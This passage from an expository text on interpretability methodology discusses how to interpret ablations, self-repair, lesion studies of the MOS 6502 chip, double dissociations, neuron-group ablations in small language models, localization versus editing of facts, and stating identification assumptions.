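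Recovery can therefore mean that the area was never essential or that something else has replaced it. Either could explain why the bias faded after LIP was silenced. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) warn in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* that such experiments are hard to interpret when a function is distributed over a large network.

Language models can also compensate for an ablation, even though their weights don't change during it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) cites two early examples of this compensation, generally called self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that take over when researchers ablate the primary ones. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate for ablated ones, and called this the Hydra effect. Hu and colleagues add that self-repair is only partial and varies in size across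 inputs.

Some compensation can happen without any backup component. Many models rescale the running state to a fixed length before using it to predict the next token. Suppose that one head contributes 3 units in the direction of the right answer, the rest of the model contributes another 3, and there are 4 units of unrelated activity at right angles to these. After rescaling to a length of 1, the signal for the right answer is

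$$\frac{6}{\sqrt{6^2+4^2}} \approx 0.83 \quad\text{with the head, and}\quad \frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2+4^2}} = 0.60 \quad\text{without it}$$

The head supplies half of the signal, but removing it lowers the result by only 28 percent. A researcher can estimate how much the later components compensate by repeating the ablation with those components fixed at their original values. This second experiment measures what the head normally contributes, while the first measures how well the model performs without the head when later components can respond.

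### Transistors that break one game

Even when nothing compensates for the loss and the effects of removal are exactly known, a lesion may not reveal what the removed part does. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results of standard neuroscience methods against how it works.

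"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports lesion experiments on a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502 chip, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*. Each experiment disabled one transistor by fixing it in the "on" state, and a game counted as broken if the system never drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
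|---|---|
| No game breaks | 1,565 |
| One game breaks | 186 |
| Two games break | 200 |
| All three games break | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to one more than the stated total.) No transistor on the chip has the job of running a particular game, though the usual logic would label some of the 186 *Donkey Kong* transistors and others *Space Invaders* transistors. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as ones that add two binary digits, and any program can use these. Removing a transistor breaks *Donkey Kong* alone if that game, unlike the other two, happens to need the transistor's circuit before the first frame.

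Testing only three games makes a transistor whose loss breaks just one of them look more specific than it is. Suppose that 10 percent of all programs need a certain transistor, and that the games are a random sample of programs. Disabling it has a 24 percent chance of breaking exactly one game (3 × 0.1 × 0.9²) and a 27 percent chance of breaking at least one (1 − 0.9³). So of the transistors like this that break any game when disabled, about 90 percent break only one, even though a tenth of all programs need each of them. Jonas and Kording also expect their results not to carry over to other games.

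Recordings were no more reliable as a guide to function. A few transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording give as examples play no direct part in setting it.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that chips and brains differ in many ways. A large mammal's brain has far more functional specialization than this chip and can reorganize after damage. But the main problem was the choice of behaviour, and this problem applies to brains too. A game uses many operations at once, so researchers can't tell from a broken game which operation failed. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could run code that repeats a single operation, such as one kind of sum. Researchers can often do something similar with language models because they choose the inputs, though even a short prompt usually involves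 several operations.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long known that when a patient has lost one ability but kept another, this is only weak evidence that the two depend on separate parts of the brain. Someone with a damaged knee may be able to walk but not run, because running puts more strain on the same knee. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defines a double dissociation as a pair of patients, one of whom does much better on task 1 than on task 2, while the other shows the reverse. His example is two people with a reading disorder called deep dyslexia.

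| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

If concrete words were simply harder, PW should have had more trouble with them too. The natural explanation is that abstract and concrete words depend on separate parts, and that each patient had damage to a different one. As *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes, this explanation assumes that the mind consists of discrete components and that brain damage can affect one while sparing the others.

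Some double dissociations are more informative than others. Suppose two tasks rely on one shared resource to different degrees. A patient with most of the resource left might score 80 percent on task 1 and 60 on task 2, and a patient with little left might score 20 and 40. The first patient does better on task 1 than on task 2 and the second does the reverse, but the second scores lower than the first on both. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. A double dissociation is more informative when each patient beats the other on one task, as CAV and PW do, because a single resource can't explain that pattern if having more of it never lowers a score.

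Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, challenged the inference from such data to separate parts. He studied an artificial network that pronounced 40 written words by way of their meanings, using "clean-up" units to help it settle on an exact meaning. Removing connections from the units for letters mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on the clean-up units, but both kinds of word used the whole network.

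Bullinaria thinks the dispute is largely about how to define a module. The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so damaging them has opposite effects whether or not they are called modules. He and Nick Chater had found that when a network spreads its processing over many units, damage causes only single dissociations. In smaller networks, one unit can have such a large effect that it acts as a module of its own, and damage to random units can then impair either task. Plaut's intermediate layers had only 10 units each, so this could explain some of the variation in his results.

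According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), Plaut also found that random damage to either pathway could cause either deficit. Bullinaria's description leaves this out. Malharin and colleagues built a simpler network, with letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to one another. They trained 10 versions, made 10 copies of each to get 100 simulated patients, and removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections at random. After damage to the connections from letters to meanings, most networks were worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some were worse at concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words.

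Malharin and colleagues counted any network that did worse on one kind of word than on the other, a much looser standard than CAV and PW meet. Still, if the same kind of damage can produce opposite deficits by chance, as their result suggests, a researcher who sees many patients and reports the two most striking may find a double dissociation in a system with no separate parts. Plaut raised the same concern about studies of single patients.

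Bullinaria also describes a double dissociation that meets the stricter standard in a network without modules. Networks learn regular items quickly because many examples follow the same rule, and frequent items quickly because they practise them more. Both kinds of item also survive damage better. With the right balance between regularity and frequency, a network can lose rare regular items first under one kind of damage and frequent irregular items first under another, even though all its units help to process both.

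Chater concludes that double dissociations can't be a general method for discovering modules, but that they still limit which theories are possible. Even a single dissociation can be useful if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. One patient could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading. A reliable double dissociation establishes that two tasks don't depend on the same resources in the same way. We can conclude the same from the ablations by Han and colleagues, in which removing neurons for language and for reasoning had different effects. Such evidence is stronger when it covers many tasks, as theirs did, rather than two.

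### Removing a group of neurons

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an ablation in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model correctly answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, in which it has to identify Simba and then the villain connected with him. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons that seemed to be related to the film, the model answered "Simba" instead. The probability of "Scar" was 24 percent, compared with 91 percent when Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

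The experiment is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons are necessary or whether other neurons could have had the same effect. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models, with his own groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he could test them all. He didn't retest Goodfire's 18 neurons and doesn't claim to refute its result.

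Yavuz's first experiment used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and 10 questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. He measured the logit difference between the right and wrong answers, which he calls the margin. Zeroing the 12 most influential neurons lowered the margin by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to 10 new ones, where the margin fell by 24 percent. By the usual standards, he had found a group of 12 neurons for answering questions about capitals.

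He then gave the same neurons the values they had on other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1 percent or less. The neurons' activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from their average of 0.12. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, a change of 0.12 should lower the margin by about 27 × 0.12/2.53 = 1.3 percent, which is close to what he found. The model relies on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital. In that respect they resemble a permissive brain area.

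### Two-step questions

Yavuz's second experiment was closer to Goodfire's. He wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and tested each of three models on the 10 or 11 it answered well enough. He set neurons to the values they had on the first step alone, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", instead of zeroing them. If this made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", he counted the answer as flipped.

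| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each work | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

So the full group was not necessary for the *Lion King* question, and on many questions no single neuron in the group was necessary. Yavuz identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin and didn't check what the models would write. He did check the output for four small subsets on the *Lion King* question in the Qwen model. All four produced "Simba", but they shared two neurons.

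Whether such alternatives exist depends partly on how confident the model is. Suppose each of the 12 neurons can lower the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the group contains three separate sets that work. If the margin is 6.5, flipping the answer takes seven neurons, and any two sets of seven must share at least two. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, but they look hard to replace only in the second. Yavuz found this pattern when he combined the results from the three models. Non-overlapping subsets worked on 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but on only 4 of the other 13. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this result is tentative.

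These neurons were much more specific than the ones in the first experiment. On their own question, they typically shifted the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, and a shift above 1 flips the answer. When Yavuz used the same neurons on a different question, with values from that question's own first step, the shift was only 0.1 to 0.2. But giving them values from an unrelated two-step question also removed about 85 to 92 percent of the margin on their own question. Part of the effect is therefore general disruption that doesn't require any information about Simba.

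Yavuz's experiments can't settle what Goodfire's neurons do, because his models are much smaller and his method is different. They do suggest further tests. Goodfire could give its 18 neurons values from riddles about other films, test smaller subsets, and report the margin before the ablation. Yavuz's control also has a weakness, because he used only one random group per question.

### Choosing the replacement value

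Zeroing and swapping gave opposite impressions of the same neurons because they test different things. The claim an ablation can support therefore depends on the replacement value.

| Replacement value | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the output depend on this activity being present? | Later layers may never normally receive a zero here |
| Average over many inputs | Does it matter that the activity differs from its usual level? | The average may be a value that never occurs |
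| Value from another input (resampling) | Does it matter which input the activity comes from? | It misses anything that all the inputs have in common |
| Value from a chosen input (patching) | Does a difference between these two inputs pass through here? | It depends on the pair, and misses whatever the two have in common |

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.5 on every two-option question and 0 on every recipe, and the model relies on it to answer with a letter. Zeroing the neuron will disrupt the answers. Resampling its activation from other two-option questions will change nothing, while resampling from recipes will have the same effect as zeroing. Yavuz's 12 neurons could be like this, because all his capital questions had the same format. His result rules out a large role for question-specific information in these neurons, but not a role for information about the type of question.

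A drug that silences brain cells is most like zeroing, so it can't distinguish a steady signal from an informative one.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers sometimes use editing to check whether they have found where a model stores a fact. To locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they can garble the model's representation of "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer predicts "Paris", then restore the original activity in one layer at a time. They take the layer that best brings back "Paris" to be the fact's location. If changing the weights there makes the model answer "Rome", this seems to confirm the location.

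Peter Hase and colleagues examined this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the strength of the localization result was a poor guide to which layer to edit, and that they could change facts by editing layers other than those where the facts seemed to be. They point out that a successful edit alone doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the edit had to be made where it was, or whether it would have worked better elsewhere.

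Suppose that layer 5 of a transformer adds "Paris" to the running state. A researcher can change the answer to "Rome" by editing layer 5, or by making layer 15 subtract "Paris" and add "Rome". The second edit works because layer 15 can affect the output, even though it had nothing to do with the original fact. An edit to layer 5 could also fail, even though the fact is stored there, because the layer may be hard to change without damaging other facts. The success or failure of an edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

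### From causal relevance to causal role

Most of the experiments in this section show only that a part is causally relevant. To find its causal role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance which operation the part is supposed to perform and predicting what else should follow. A good prediction specifies where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. Competing accounts of the part should predict different results.

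One example comes from mice that had to remember which movement to make. During the delay before they moved, activity in an area at the front of the motor cortex in both hemispheres predicted the coming movement. Each hemisphere might have maintained this activity on its own, held a spare copy for the other, or needed the other to maintain it. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, and its activity quickly returned to the right pattern once the silencing ended. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the pattern didn't recover by the end of the delay.

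The best-fitting explanation is that either hemisphere can keep the plan and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one hemisphere and measured only the final movement, they could have concluded that the area isn't important. The experiment was informative because they compared two interventions and recorded what happened between the silencing and the movement.

The same approach would work for the 12 French neurons. If they raise the odds of French words, ablating them should lower those odds whatever the topic. If they determine which language an ambiguous word belongs to, the damage should be greatest on words such as "pain" and "chat", and should shrink when the text contains an obvious clue to the language. Average loss on French text would rise in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

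### Stating the assumptions

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers should state what has to be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. The idea comes from economics, where such conditions are called identification assumptions. A claim based on patching, for example, assumes that the chosen components include all the relevant pathways, that patching doesn't switch on a normally inactive pathway, and that the score measures the behaviour of interest.

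The assumption about inactive pathways matters in practice. Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that seemed to represent a known feature, and the model's behaviour changed as expected. But activating a perpendicular direction in the same small subspace had the same effect, so the result didn't show that the model normally uses the first direction.

Lin and Liu propose that researchers state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and, if so, which method supports it. In the main text, researchers should list their assumptions, give evidence for each, say how to test it or what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. Lin and Liu checked 10 interpretability papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions informally. They report the same result for a second set of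 30 papers, but this is much weaker evidence because the people checking them read only basic details and abstracts, which seldom show what sections a paper contains.

Lin and Liu also count the papers that treat a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions. They found 19 or 26 in the set of 30, depending on how they resolved disagreements between the two people who rated the papers. They chose the first 10 papers on purpose, so neither set can establish how common the problem is across the field.

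Some people object to Lin and Liu's proposal because they see interpretability as engineering, where a method only has to work. Lin and Liu reply that such papers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. Others may think it is too early for formal rules, but the proposal doesn't impose any particular theory of causation, and the experiments rely on assumptions whether or not anyone writes them down.

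The third objection, that authors will copy the same few sentences into every paper, is the most serious of the three. Lin and Liu suggest asking reviewers to watch for this, but that may not be enough. Much depends on how specific the assumptions are. "The intervention isolates the mechanism" is hard to test, whereas researchers can easily test "silencing Nif leaves HVC working normally" by recording from HVC. Otchy and colleagues found that the latter assumption was false.
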